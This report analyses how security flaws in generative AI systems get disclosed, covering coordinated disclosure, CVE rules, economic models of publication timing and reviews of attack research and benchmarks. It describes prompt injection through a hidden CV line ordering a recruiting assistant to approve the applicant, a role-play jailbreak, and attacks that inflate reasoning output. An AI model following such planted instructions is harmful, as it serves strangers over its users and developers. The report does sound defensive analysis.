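# The evidence on generative AI security and the incentives that shape what is disclosed

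## How a flaw in an AI system becomes publicly known

Generative AI systems produce text, images, computer code or other material in response to a prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known examples, and companies now build the same models into search engines, office software and programming tools. Like other software, these systems have security flaws. Outside researchers, the companies' own staff, customers and criminals all find them. The public hears of only some, depending on a series of decisions by people who often have their own reasons to speak up or keep quiet.

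### Where flaws arise

A model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one small piece (a token) at a time. People rarely use a model on its own. A product's developer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before anything the user types. Software may fetch documents or web pages and add them to the model's input, which engineers call retrieval. The model's output may trigger tools, which are programs that send an email, query a database or run code. The product also includes ordinary software, such as the web page, the login and the store of past conversations. Agents, which carry out several steps without asking, have even more parts. In May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA (2026), released guidance with partner agencies. The law firm Reed Smith's description of that guidance lists a model, inputs, tools, permissions,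 outside data, memory and outputs for each agent.

A software company might build a recruiting assistant on a model rented from an AI laboratory. The assistant reads CVs, scores them against a job advertisement and books interviews. The model may produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. The system prompt may contain a password that a user can get the model to repeat. The CVs come from strangers and may contain instructions to the model. The assistant's tools may have more permissions than the job needs, so one bad output could cancel every interview in the calendar. The surrounding software can have the same bugs as any website.

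A prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in a model's input so that the system follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's or developer's. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the CV for interview. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. For example, a recruiter might get a limerick from an assistant that the company has configured to refuse to write them, by asking for a training leaflet in which a character recites one.

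An ordinary bug in an AI product may not involve the model. For example, if a recruiting assistant's server does not check who owns a saved shortlist, a recruiter who opens an old link may see another firm's candidates. A post in home.social's *#cisa* feed reports that CISA has added an SQL injection flaw in LiteLLM, a program that passes requests on to models, to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. In an SQL injection, a database treats text that should be data as a command.

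### Flaw, hazard, vulnerability, incident

The terms for these problems overlap, and different professions use them differently. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a shared form for reporting problems in AI systems, uses "flaw" as the broadest term. A flaw is any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of a written or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects of using the system. An incident is a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. "Vulnerability" has exactly the same definition as "hazard", but security professionals use the former and safety engineers the latter.

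The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, which runs the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, uses a narrower definition. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that an attacker can exploit, damaging confidentiality, integrity or availability. The hidden line in the CV qualifies because a stranger can use it to corrupt the scores. If the assistant marks down older applicants without being attacked, that is a flaw and a hazard but hardly a vulnerability. An incident occurs when an employer rejects someone because of it. The limerick is a flaw because it breaks the company's policy, but it is hard to name a security property that it damages.

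Longpre and colleagues deliberately chose the broad word "flaw". Their definition draws partly on Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), who argued in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that people reported harms from AI in an ad hoc way and that machine learning needed its own disclosure process, one that covered more than security.

### From private report to public record

Coordinated disclosure means telling the vendor about a flaw privately and publishing it after a fix or an agreed deadline. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness and deployment. The process is meant to reduce attackers' advantage while a repair is under way. The finder and the vendor may manage it themselves, but a third party can coordinate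 if several vendors share the problem or one stops responding.

A vulnerability disclosure program (VDP) is a vendor's published channel and rules for reporting flaws, without payment. A bug bounty also pays for valid reports. Both normally state a scope, meaning the systems and types of flaw for which the vendor accepts reports. CISA wrote the guide *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) with American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners. It recommends a wide scope and a safe harbor, the vendor's promise not to take legal action over good-faith research done under its rules. It also recommends time limits for the embargo, the agreed period of silence before publication. A long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, since an attacker may find the same flaw independently.

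The public usually learns of a flaw in an AI system through security advisories and CVE records. An advisory describes the vulnerability, the affected versions and the fix. A CVE record gives the vulnerability a common identifier. Many of the organizations that issue these identifiers, called CVE Numbering Authorities, are vendors, who get the first chance to assign one to a flaw in their own products. One record on CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* pages, kept by Luxembourg's incident response center, concerns prompt injection in GitLab, a platform on which programmers store and review code. It lists three ranges of affected versions and credits a researcher who reported the problem through GitLab's bug bounty. It also links to a discussion and a technical report, both marked as needing permission to view, so the public may see only an outline of a published flaw.

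### Six places to drop out

If the recruiting assistant in the earlier example does follow the hidden line in the CV, someone has to look for the flaw and find it before it can become public. The company sells only to employers, so a researcher needs a customer's account, and the terms of service may prohibit reverse engineering or automated data collection. Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) argues that broad readings of such terms can deter researchers from looking. A tester who tries three phrasings and gets sensible scores each time may well stop before finding the flaw.

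Someone who finds a flaw in an AI system may not know where to report it. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, run by AI developers, government agencies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts. Many researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had channels for such reports. Only 3 of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, and the forms have between 7 and 53 fields. Some people post their jailbreaks on social media instead of reporting them privately, which makes the flaw public without the rest of the disclosure process, and others do nothing. Lauren McIlvenny, an adviser to the project, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* that many AI flaws have likely gone unreported. This is an informed judgment, as nobody has a count of unreported flaws.

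When a vendor receives a report, its staff may be unable to reproduce the problem, may already know about it, or may agree that it happens but rule it out of scope. *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2026) catalogues how AI vendors' policies handle reporting channels, eligibility and scope, among other things. At the CVE Program (2026) forum on AI-enabled discovery in July, participants described more duplicates and false positives. These delay the handling of good reports.

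Accepting a report does not guarantee a fix. The software company may regard the hidden line as the AI laboratory's problem because the model followed it, while the laboratory may answer that the company should never have let strangers' text reach a model that can use the booking tool. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a position paper on AI and vulnerability disclosure, lists the ownership of a vulnerability as an unresolved problem.

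Finally, someone has to publish the flaw. The vendor can repair the assistant and say nothing, or can require a non-disclosure agreement as a condition of its vulnerability reporting program; CISA and its partners advise against both. If the vendor refuses to request a CVE identifier or cannot be reached, MITRE, a numbering authority of last resort, will consider a request from the finder. Once a flaw is public, a vendor with numbering rights has 72 hours to respond before the decision about an identifier passes to a higher body in the CVE Program. The program forbids its members to assign an identifier to a vulnerability they do not intend to disclose, unless it is already public or soon will be, so there is no record if the vendor and finder both keep quiet.

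The same hidden line may also work on a rival's recruiting assistant. A flaw that works against several vendors' systems is called transferable. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, so the finder has to notify each company separately and may have to repeat the whole process each time. Their FLARE-AI form is meant to send one report to many recipients, but only a few organizations had agreed to receive the reports when *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the form in July.

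### Hosted models and installed software

Disclosure practice grew up around software that customers install. GitLab's versions have numbers, and a customer who runs an old one has to replace it, so the vendor has to tell the customer. A hosted model runs on the vendor's own computers. The vendor can change the model, its system prompt or a filter overnight. As Longpre and colleagues point out, users often cannot see which version they are using, and after a repair nobody outside may be able to reproduce the flaw. (Models whose files anyone can download are closer to installed software. A tester can keep the copy that failed.)

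The usual reasons for publishing a flaw are weaker when the model is hosted. CISA and its partners object to silent fixes partly because customers are less likely to install a fix that nobody has described, but customers of a hosted model have nothing to install. The CVE Program recommends disclosure when a vulnerability could do significant harm or when people other than the vendor need to act or assess their risk. After a silent fix, a vendor can more easily convince itself that neither condition applies. Customers may still want to know whether someone used the flaw against them before it was fixed, and other vendors' systems may have the same flaw.

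A model's output also varies between runs. Suppose the hidden line works in one run out of 20. An employee who tries it 20 times has a 36% chance of never seeing it work (0.95 to the power of 20), and might reasonably close the report as not reproducible. The employee would need 59 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Longpre and Appel therefore ask that reports state how often the unwanted output appears.

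Vendors can reduce some AI flaws but not remove them. SQL injection, by contrast, has a known fix, the parameterized query, which keeps data separate from commands. David C argues that language models have no such separation to enforce, because instructions and data reach the model as one stream of tokens. He thinks it very possible that developers will never fully mitigate prompt injection. CyberScoop notes that some independent researchers and AI companies take a similar view of prompt injection and jailbreaks. If they are right, these flaws can only be partly fixed, and an embargo that lasts until the fix has no clear end date. The CVE Program also advises that, in most cases, bypassing an inherently imperfect detection technique should not count as a vulnerability. On a plain reading, that excludes many ways around a filter that screens prompts.

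*Mind the Gap* concludes from such differences that adapting the existing processes to AI is "doomed to fail". The CVE Program has taken the opposite approach and bars its members from deciding whether to assign an identifier solely on the basis that a product is AI or runs in the cloud. The GitLab record suggests that the existing process can handle prompt injection when the product has numbered versions. *Mind the Gap* has the stronger case on hosted models, though "doomed" seems too strong because vendors can still publish dated notices.

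### How the losses multiply

The number of flaws that become public through the coordinated route is the number that exist multiplied by the share that remains after each step. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 flaws in hosted models and 1,000 ordinary bugs in installed AI software. Each percentage is a share of the flaws left after the previous step.

| Step | Hosted-model flaws: share passing | Left of 1,000 | Installed-software bugs: share passing | Left of 1,000 |
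| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone looks | 50% | 500 | 50% | 500 |
| Finds it | 40% | 200 | 40% | 200 |
| Reports it | 50% | 100 | 80% | 160 |
| Vendor accepts it | 60% | 60 | 75% | 120 |
| Vendor fixes it | 75% | 45 | 90% | 108 |
| Somebody publishes it | 40% | 18 | 75% | 81 |

No single step here is severe, yet fewer than 2% of the hosted-model flaws become public. This loss matters more because it is uneven, which leaves a sample that is unrepresentative as well as small. Hosted-model flaws and ordinary bugs started in equal numbers, but ordinary bugs make up 82% of the 99 flaws in the public record. The passing rates of the two groups differ by less than a factor of two at each step, but these differences compound to a factor of four and a half.

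Trends are just as hard to interpret. If everyone who found a flaw in a hosted model reported it, instead of half of them, the count would rise from 18 to 36 without any change in the systems. A similar effect may be contributing to the growth of the CVE catalogue as a whole, which added 48,171 records in 2025. *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) quotes the analyst Jerry Gamblin, who expected another 70,135 in 2026. At the July forum, Gamblin attributed part of the growth to the larger number of organizations that now identify and report vulnerabilities.

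Working back from the 18 to the original 1,000 requires all six rates. A vendor could in principle supply the later rates from its own files, but those files begin when someone first reports a flaw, so they contain nothing about flaws that nobody looked for, found or reported.

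## Economic models of disclosure, applied to AI systems

Someone who has found a flaw can keep quiet, publish it at once, or tell the vendor privately and set a deadline. Security researchers have argued over these options since at least the 1990s, when people tired of waiting for patches set up public mailing lists for what they called full disclosure. Publication warns users and puts pressure on the vendor, but it also informs attackers. Economists and security researchers later built models of this choice. The early models concern installed software, and their conclusions depend mostly on how fast the vendor responds and how likely someone else is to find the same flaw.

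### Deadlines and patch speed

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a body such as CERT/CC that chooses how long to keep a flaw secret, called the protected period. The vendor then chooses when to release a patch. The vendor pays for the patch but bears only part of its customers' losses, so it typically patches later than would be best for everyone. A shorter protected period makes delay more costly to the vendor, but with no protected period, attackers learn of the flaw before a patch can exist. The best policy is therefore usually somewhere between immediate disclosure and indefinite secrecy. If some users can protect themselves with a workaround, the protected period should be shorter, although the presence of those users may leave the others worse off.

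The case for a deadline assumes that publication speeds up patches. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), using records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If that chance stays constant over time, the average wait for a patch falls to about 40% of what it would be without disclosure.

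Newer data fit the idea that vendors work to deadlines. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to vendors and gives them 120 days to fix the flaws. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Google's Chrome team fixed outside reports in a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026. Neither figure has a comparison group of vendors with no deadline, so both are weaker evidence than the 2010 study.

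### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked whether a finder should tell the vendor at all. Suppose the vendor releases its fix and its advisory together. Attackers then learn of the flaw while many users have yet to install the fix, which causes losses C<sub>pub</sub>. If the finder keeps quiet, there are no losses unless somebody rediscovers the flaw, which happens with probability p<sub>r</sub>. Rescorla assumed, in favor of disclosure, that the rediscoverer is always an attacker. The attacker exploits the flaw privately, causing losses C<sub>priv</sub>, until the public finds out and the losses C<sub>pub</sub> follow as well. Disclosure reduces expected losses only if

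p<sub>r</sub> (C<sub>priv</sub> + C<sub>pub</sub>) > C<sub>pub</sub>

If private attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, p<sub>r</sub> has to exceed 80%.

To estimate p<sub>r</sub>, Rescorla assumed that people find flaws in random order. If the stock of flaws is limited, the rate of discovery should fall as a program ages. If the stock is practically unlimited, the rate should stay flat and two people will almost never find the same flaw. He used flaws listed in ICAT, an index kept by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and found no reliable decline for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline.

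Pooling 1,391 flaws gave a steeper decline, with a half-life of about 2.8 years, though Rescorla warned that this method exaggerates the decline. On the pooled curve, the chance that somebody finds a given flaw is about 6% within 90 days and 22% within a year. Even if somebody eventually finds every flaw, future losses count for less than present ones. At a discount rate of 3% a year, disclosure is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker would cause losses at least 12% greater than discovery by a well-meaning researcher. At 12% a year, the losses would have to be at least 52% greater. Rescorla concluded that the data did not justify the effort spent on finding new examples of known types of flaw. He thought that research into new types, which would have included the first work on prompt injection, might well be worthwhile.

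Critics disputed the value of p<sub>r</sub>, the probability that someone else would independently rediscover a bug. Cramer (2004) objected to the assumption that it was very low, and Thor Lancelot Simon wrote that, in his experience, others were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla replied that independent rediscovery was an open question that had not been studied enough.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found that at least two separate parties had reported 12.7% of the serious flaws it examined. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome (195 of 1,798 records) and 21.9% for Android (77 of 352). Earlier estimates ranged from under 1% to 9%. The paper also cites a RAND Corporation study of a private collection of flaws, which found that 5.76% became public through rediscovery within a year, and under 1% within 90 days. The results differ partly because of the data each study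 used. A count of duplicate reports leaves out attackers, who don't file any, and stops when the flaw becomes public. RAND's collection contained only flaws that had stayed secret, perhaps because they were hard to find.

These rates predate the large-scale use of AI tools to search code. Willy Tarreau, a programmer quoted in Willison (2026), says that reports to the Linux kernel's security list rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years, and that duplicates, which "never happened before", now arrive daily. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), a kernel maintainer, sees different groups report the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) estimates that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, are reported more than once. This is an impression rather than a count,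 but it is well above the 2017 rates.

Laboratory tests suggest that some developers go too far when they conclude that a flaw found with a language model is as good as public. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models 18 attempts each at six bugs linked to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. One model found the target bug five times, another found it once, and the third never did. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), models given the vulnerable files could rediscover most of a set of AI-found vulnerabilities, but only over repeated runs, and a mixture of models did better than a single model. Even a low success rate per attempt can produce many duplicate findings when thousands of people run such searches.

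In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) say that a private deadline protects users only if attackers do not already know of the flaw, the vendor patches it before others rediscover it, and attackers take longer to work backwards from the patch than users take to install it. They argue that AI weakens all three conditions. The records that Lbath and colleagues examined do not yet show this in attacks. Among flaws that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of their CVE record, the median time to listing was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. But Lbath and colleagues also describe a flaw in the programming language PHP that three parties reported within six weeks and that attackers tried to exploit before the embargo ended.

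### A worked example

Rescorla compared telling the vendor with telling nobody. A finder who decides to tell the vendor must still choose between reporting privately and publishing immediately. The following illustration uses invented numbers.

Let q be the chance that attackers already know of the flaw. The vendor takes s weeks to fix it if it stays secret and f weeks if the finder publishes it. Attackers do the same damage each week once they know. Under secrecy, the expected number of weeks of damage is q × s. Under publication all attackers know, so it is f. Publication is better when

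f < q × s

Suppose that s is 26 and f is 4. If q is 0.2, secrecy causes 5.2 weeks of damage, which is more than publication causes. If q is 0.1, secrecy causes 2.6 weeks of damage and is the better choice. The two options cause equal damage when q is 4/26, or about 15%. The table adds a deadline of 13 weeks.

| Policy | Expected weeks of damage, q = 0.1 | Expected weeks of damage, q = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
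| Secrecy until a fix in week 26 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| Immediate publication, fix in week 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 13-week deadline, vendor meets it | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 13-week deadline, vendor misses it and needs 4 more weeks | 5.3 | 6.6 |

In both columns, a deadline is the best policy if the vendor meets it and the worst if the vendor misses it. With these numbers, the finder should set a deadline only if the vendor has at least about a two-thirds chance of meeting it.

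The case for secrecy at q = 0.1 is fragile because the formula counts only attackers who know of the flaw at the start. Others may find it while the vendor works on a fix. Rescorla's pooled curve gives a 12% chance of discovery within 26 weeks. If attackers make all these discoveries, on average halfway through that period, they add 0.9 × 0.12 × 13, or 1.4 weeks, of expected exposure. The total under secrecy is then 4.0 weeks, the same as under publication.

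Other assumptions favor publication too much. A fall from 26 weeks to 4 is far larger than the one in the 2010 data. If publication cuts the wait to 40% of its original length, it reduces expected damage only when q is above 0.4, which is higher than any of the rediscovery rates above. Public and private attacks are also unlikely to do equal damage each week. Rescorla expected private attacks to do less harm because fewer attackers know about the flaw. Bagnall points out that language models make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into an attack. If public attacks do twice as much damage a week, the break-even point in the example rises from 15% to 31%.

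More frequent rediscovery therefore strengthens the case for publication only if publication still speeds up the fix. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*, under new kernel documentation AI-found bugs should be reported publicly, which amounts to setting q close to 1. In iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, the developer Greg Dahlman argues in reply that AI has made flaws much easier to find but not correspondingly easier to fix, and that shorter embargoes won't change this. In the formula, if a maintainer is already working at full capacity, f is about as large as s, and publication can't be the better choice whatever q is.

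In Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a hacker decides whether to search for unknown flaws. Disclosure can be the best policy only when searching takes few resources, because a hacker who would have attacked anyway gains less from an announcement. Landolt and colleagues note that the model also requires enough users to install the patch.

### Flaws without a full fix

All of this assumes that a fix eventually ends the damage. For prompt injection and jailbreaks it may not. Some vendors take a similar view of their own products, as the title of *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* suggests. Publication can then help only if the people it warns protect themselves. Let d be the share by which they cut their exposure. Secrecy costs q weeks of damage for every week that passes and publication costs 1 − d, so publication is better when

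1 − d < q

An employer warned that its recruiting assistant follows hidden instructions in CVs can remove the assistant's booking tool and have a person read the top-ranked CVs. If this prevents 70% of the damage, publication is the better choice when q is above 0.3. Hidden text in a CV is a well-known trick, so q may be much higher than that. It would be lower for an odd string of characters that a researcher's program found after a month of searching.

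Jailbreaks are different because the attacker is often the user, so warning users doesn't protect the victim of a fraud committed with a jailbroken model. With d close to zero, publication fails the test at any value of q below 1, and only pressure on the vendor or what other researchers can learn could justify it.

### Fixes on the vendor's own servers

Rescorla's inequality assumes that a fix reveals the flaw. In a footnote, he allowed that finding flaws might be worthwhile if vendors could fix them without disclosing them, but he doubted that they could, because attackers were rumored to reverse-engineer patches. A hosted model has no patch for attackers to reverse-engineer or for customers to install. By contrast, Lbath and colleagues cite research finding that a patch for software on company computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines.

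Once the provider of a hosted AI system fixes a flaw, no customer is still running the old version. This makes a private report followed by a quick fix more attractive than it was for installed software, and it makes publication after the fix less harmful. The finder has little reason to stay silent forever unless the flaw also affects other products or the fix is incomplete.

Whether to publish before the fix depends on more than how fast the vendor can repair the flaw, because the break-even value of q is the ratio of f to s. If a vendor can change a filter in one day but leaves private reports unanswered for 26 weeks, the ratio is 1 to 182, and publishing first is better when q is above about 0.5%. If the same vendor acts on private reports within two days, q has to be above 50%. A finder can therefore make a much better choice if they know how the vendor treated earlier reports.

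### Transfer and variants

When a flaw affects several vendors, a private report to one of them leaves the others exposed. Suppose that four vendors of equal size have the same flaw, q is 0.1 and the finder looks one year ahead. If the finder tells only one vendor, which takes 26 weeks to fix the flaw, the expected damage is 0.1 × (26 + 3 × 52), or 18.2 vendor-weeks. If the finder publishes and each vendor takes four weeks, the expected damage is 16 vendor-weeks. Publication is therefore better than a private report to one vendor, although it was worse at the same q when only one vendor had the flaw. Telling all four vendors privately reduces the expected damage to 10.4 vendor-weeks, which is better than either alternative unless the extra recipients leak the flaw. Transfer therefore supports shared private reporting more than it supports immediate publication.

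Variants of an attack strengthen the case for secrecy. A vendor may block the reported wording of a prompt while other wordings still work. Suppose that a quarter of the weekly damage continues after the fix, again over one year. Publication then leads to 4 + 0.25 × 48, or 16 weeks' worth of damage. With q at 0.2, secrecy leads to 0.2 × (26 + 0.25 × 26), or 6.5 weeks' worth. The break-even value of q rises from 15% to 49% because publication gives every attacker a method that the fix only partly stops. However, publication also informs defenders. If it brought in enough outside researchers to close the variants along with the original, it would lead to only 4 weeks' worth of damage, which is again less than under secrecy.

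### Which quantities have measurements

The figures above for s and f, and the rediscovery rates used as a proxy for q, come from ordinary software. They apply fairly well to the login page or database code of an AI product. None of these studies measured them for jailbreaks or prompt injection, and there is little reason to expect the values to carry over. Trying a new prompt takes seconds and no programming skill, so far more people may find the same flaw.

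An older study cited by Lbath and colleagues found that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability completely. *X.js* (2026) is more relevant to AI products. It counts cases in which a package for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs, gets another advisory for the same type of vulnerability after a patch. There were 61 such cases in AI agents and tools, a median of 11 days after the previous advisory. These cases may involve different bugs in different code, so they show that a type of flaw recurs but not that the earlier fixes failed. They also concern the software around the model rather than the model's behavior.

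Some of the missing numbers would be easier to get for hosted models than for installed software. A tester can estimate transfer by running the same input on several products. A vendor that keeps its users' conversations can search them for earlier uses of a reported prompt, which would give a direct lower estimate of q. The maker of an installed program rarely sees what happens on its customers' machines. The vendor of a hosted model also knows when a report arrived and when its filter changed, which gives s. The share d is harder to estimate, since somebody would have to check whether warned customers changed their settings. The person deciding whether to publish is usually an outsider, who has none of the vendor's records.

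## Reviews of the literature: how much there is and how sound it is

Researchers also disclose flaws in papers, which they can publish without a CVE record, advisory or fix. Several groups have reviewed these papers in bulk, some to count and sort them and others to check how carefully the researchers worked.

### Counting the papers

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reviewed 932 papers about attacks on large language models (LLMs). The papers came from the Promptfoo LLM Security Database. The study used Gemini 3.1 Pro to list every attack that works through a model's input, leaving out attacks on its training. Gemini found at least one such attack in 863 papers: 45 from 2023, 194 from 2024, 365 from 2025 and 259 from 2026. The 2026 figure runs only to April 10, about 100 days, which makes 2.6 papers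 a day compared with one a day in 2025, although the database may also have become better at finding papers.

The database is far from complete. Iyer and colleagues checked it against the references of a separate survey on the security of AI agents, and it had 8 of the 26 attack papers that fell within its scope. If it has the same share of all such papers, about 3,000 exist. Because the sample is small, the number could plausibly be anywhere from 1,900 to 5,600, and papers cited in a survey on agents may not be typical.

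Another count covers AI safety research more generally. A language model classified papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three large machine learning conferences, based on their titles and abstracts. It labelled 9 of 2,701 papers as AI safety papers in 2019 (0.3%) and 744 of 12,249 in 2025 (6.1%).

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, uses a much broader definition. Its *Research Almanac*, last updated in August 2026, tracks English-language research on AI and other technologies. According to the almanac's *AI safety* page, authors at American organizations contributed to 11,829 articles on AI safety between 2019 and 2024 (21% of the total), and authors at Chinese organizations contributed to 6,772 (12%). These figures imply a total of about 56,000 articles.

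An earlier edition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, counted about 45,000 articles between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. It attributed 30% of them, or about 13,500, to American authors. The newer edition has fewer American articles, even though it replaces 2018 with 2024 and American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. The drop therefore probably comes from a change in the data. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate records of where authors work. Comparing the two editions would wrongly suggest that American output fell.

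In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) found nearly 50,000 papers on LLM safety in Semantic Scholar, an index of academic papers, from the two years after ChatGPT launched in November 2022.

| What the count includes | Period | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers on attacks against LLMs in one database | 2023 to April 2026 | 932 |
| AI safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 2019 to 2024 | 585 |
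| English-language articles on AI safety, broadly defined (ETO) | 2019 to 2024 | about 56,000 |
| Papers on LLM safety (Semantic Scholar) | November 2022 to November 2024 | nearly 50,000 |
| English-language articles on LLMs of any kind (ETO) | 2019 to 2024 | over 130,000 |
| Papers on LLMs of any kind (Semantic Scholar) | November 2022 to November 2024 | over 250,000 |

ETO's count of AI safety research for the same six years is almost a hundred times the conference count, partly because the conferences accept only 20% to 30% of submissions, while ETO covers publications of all sorts. The definitions also differ. ETO trained a model to find "everything in the ballpark" of AI safety and warns that the model sometimes includes articles that do not belong. In the conference count, fairness, truthfulness and explainability are separate classes. Chu and colleagues count a paper on chatbots that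 invent facts as safety research, but it is not in the conference count or the attack corpus. ETO also leaves out articles published only in Chinese, so its figures for China are low by an unknown amount.

Each count is more useful for tracking how many papers meet its definition over time than for comparison with the other counts. Dividing the 932 attack papers by any of the larger totals would not give the share of safety research that concerns attacks.

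### Attack papers and defense papers

The attack corpus excludes papers that only propose defenses, so it can't be used to compare the amounts of attack and defense research. The conference data allow a rough comparison, in which attack papers are slightly more common. Among 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to 2026, the classifier put 286 under red teaming (deliberate testing by people or programs acting as attackers) and 252 under the two defense categories, safeguards (199) and monitoring (53).

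However, another 457 papers concern alignment training, much of which aims to make models behave as their developers intend. If these count as defense, there are 709 defense papers, two and a half times the number of attack papers. The 298 papers on adversarial robustness could count as either attack or defense, because researchers in that field both attack models and harden them. The data therefore do not show that researchers in general neglect defense.

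### Which attacks the benchmarks test

Researchers often test attacks on benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks with scoring rules. Iyer and colleagues asked whether well-known benchmarks cover the attacks in the literature. They listed 507 attack types, 401 from the corpus and 106 from other security literature or their own reasoning. They sorted these types by four goals: getting prohibited content from a model, hijacking a system or its tools, extracting information, and disrupting the service. They also sorted them by six kinds of defense that an attack can get around, giving a grid of 24 cells.

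Of the 507 types of attack, 377 are meant to get prohibited content. This is still the main goal in new research, but its share of the distinct attacks in each half-year fell from 92% in late 2023 to 74% in early 2026, while the share for hijacking rose from 5% to 16%.

HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, covers four of the grid's 24 cells, all for attacks that seek prohibited content. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test prompt injection in agents, cover two others. Together the three benchmarks cover 25% of the grid, and three more jailbreak benchmarks cover no additional cells. None of the six covers service disruption. Researchers have shown that an attacker can make a model produce up to 46 times as much reasoning text while its answers stay correct. A benchmark that scores only the content of answers would miss this, although the operator would pay for the extra computing.

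The 25% figure depends on giving every cell the same weight. The six covered cells contain 409 of the 507 attack types, so the same benchmarks cover about 80% of types. Iyer and colleagues prefer the lower figure because the number of types in a cell reflects how much attention researchers have paid to it, not how dangerous it is. Their objection is fair, but equal weights don't measure danger either.

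The grid also depends on how the authors classified each attack. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test whether injected instructions can steal data. Yet the cell for indirect injection and data theft is empty, probably because the authors classified 45 of the 49 types of indirect injection as hijacking.

Coverage is probably better than the audit suggests, at least for agents. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes 11 agent benchmarks, nine of which were not in the audit. Some of these test direct prompt injection or the poisoning of an agent's memory. None focuses mainly on service disruption, so the gap in that area looks real.

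A lack of benchmarks for some attacks can affect which flaws researchers look for. A researcher with a new jailbreak can run it on an existing benchmark and compare the result with earlier papers, while one who finds a new way to run up a company's computing bill has to design the test first and has fewer results to compare it with. The jailbreak is therefore easier to write up, even if it does less harm. A large number of papers on one type of attack also does not show that criminals use it often.

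The review also gives some evidence of how often researchers rediscover AI flaws, a rate that the economic models require but lack. The papers contain 1,173 claims to have introduced a new attack. While checking for conflicting claims, Iyer and colleagues found five cases in which researchers had rediscovered an earlier attack without crediting it. That is under 0.5% of the claims, but it is a minimum because their checks would often miss a rediscovery under a new name. Names in this field vary widely; one well-known attack, GCG, appears under 29 names in 376 papers.

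Two experts checked 200 of the automated classifications by hand and found 92% of them correct. In 13 papers that an expert read in full, the model had found 76 of 85 attacks. The nine it missed were all lesser-known attacks, so the corpus probably understates the variety of the research.

### Nine pitfalls in 72 papers

In *Chasing Shadows*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Evertz, Risse and colleagues examined the quality of published work. They searched eight leading conferences, four in security and four in software engineering, for papers from 2023 and 2024 in which an LLM was essential to the research. Of more than 1,000 candidates, 72 met their criteria. Fifteen researchers checked all 72 for nine pitfalls, meaning weaknesses in method that can make results misleading or impossible to repeat.

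Two reviewers read each paper separately and then discussed their differences. They sent 25 of the 648 decisions to a larger group. The reviewers' agreement averaged 0.55 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This is moderate, so another team might have labeled some papers differently. For each pitfall, the reviewers recorded whether it was present throughout the paper, present in part of it, or likely but unproven. The table shows the five most common pitfalls.

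| Pitfall | Present | Partly present | Likely present | Papers affected | Papers that discuss it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model ambiguity | 53 | 9 | 0 | 62 | 0 |
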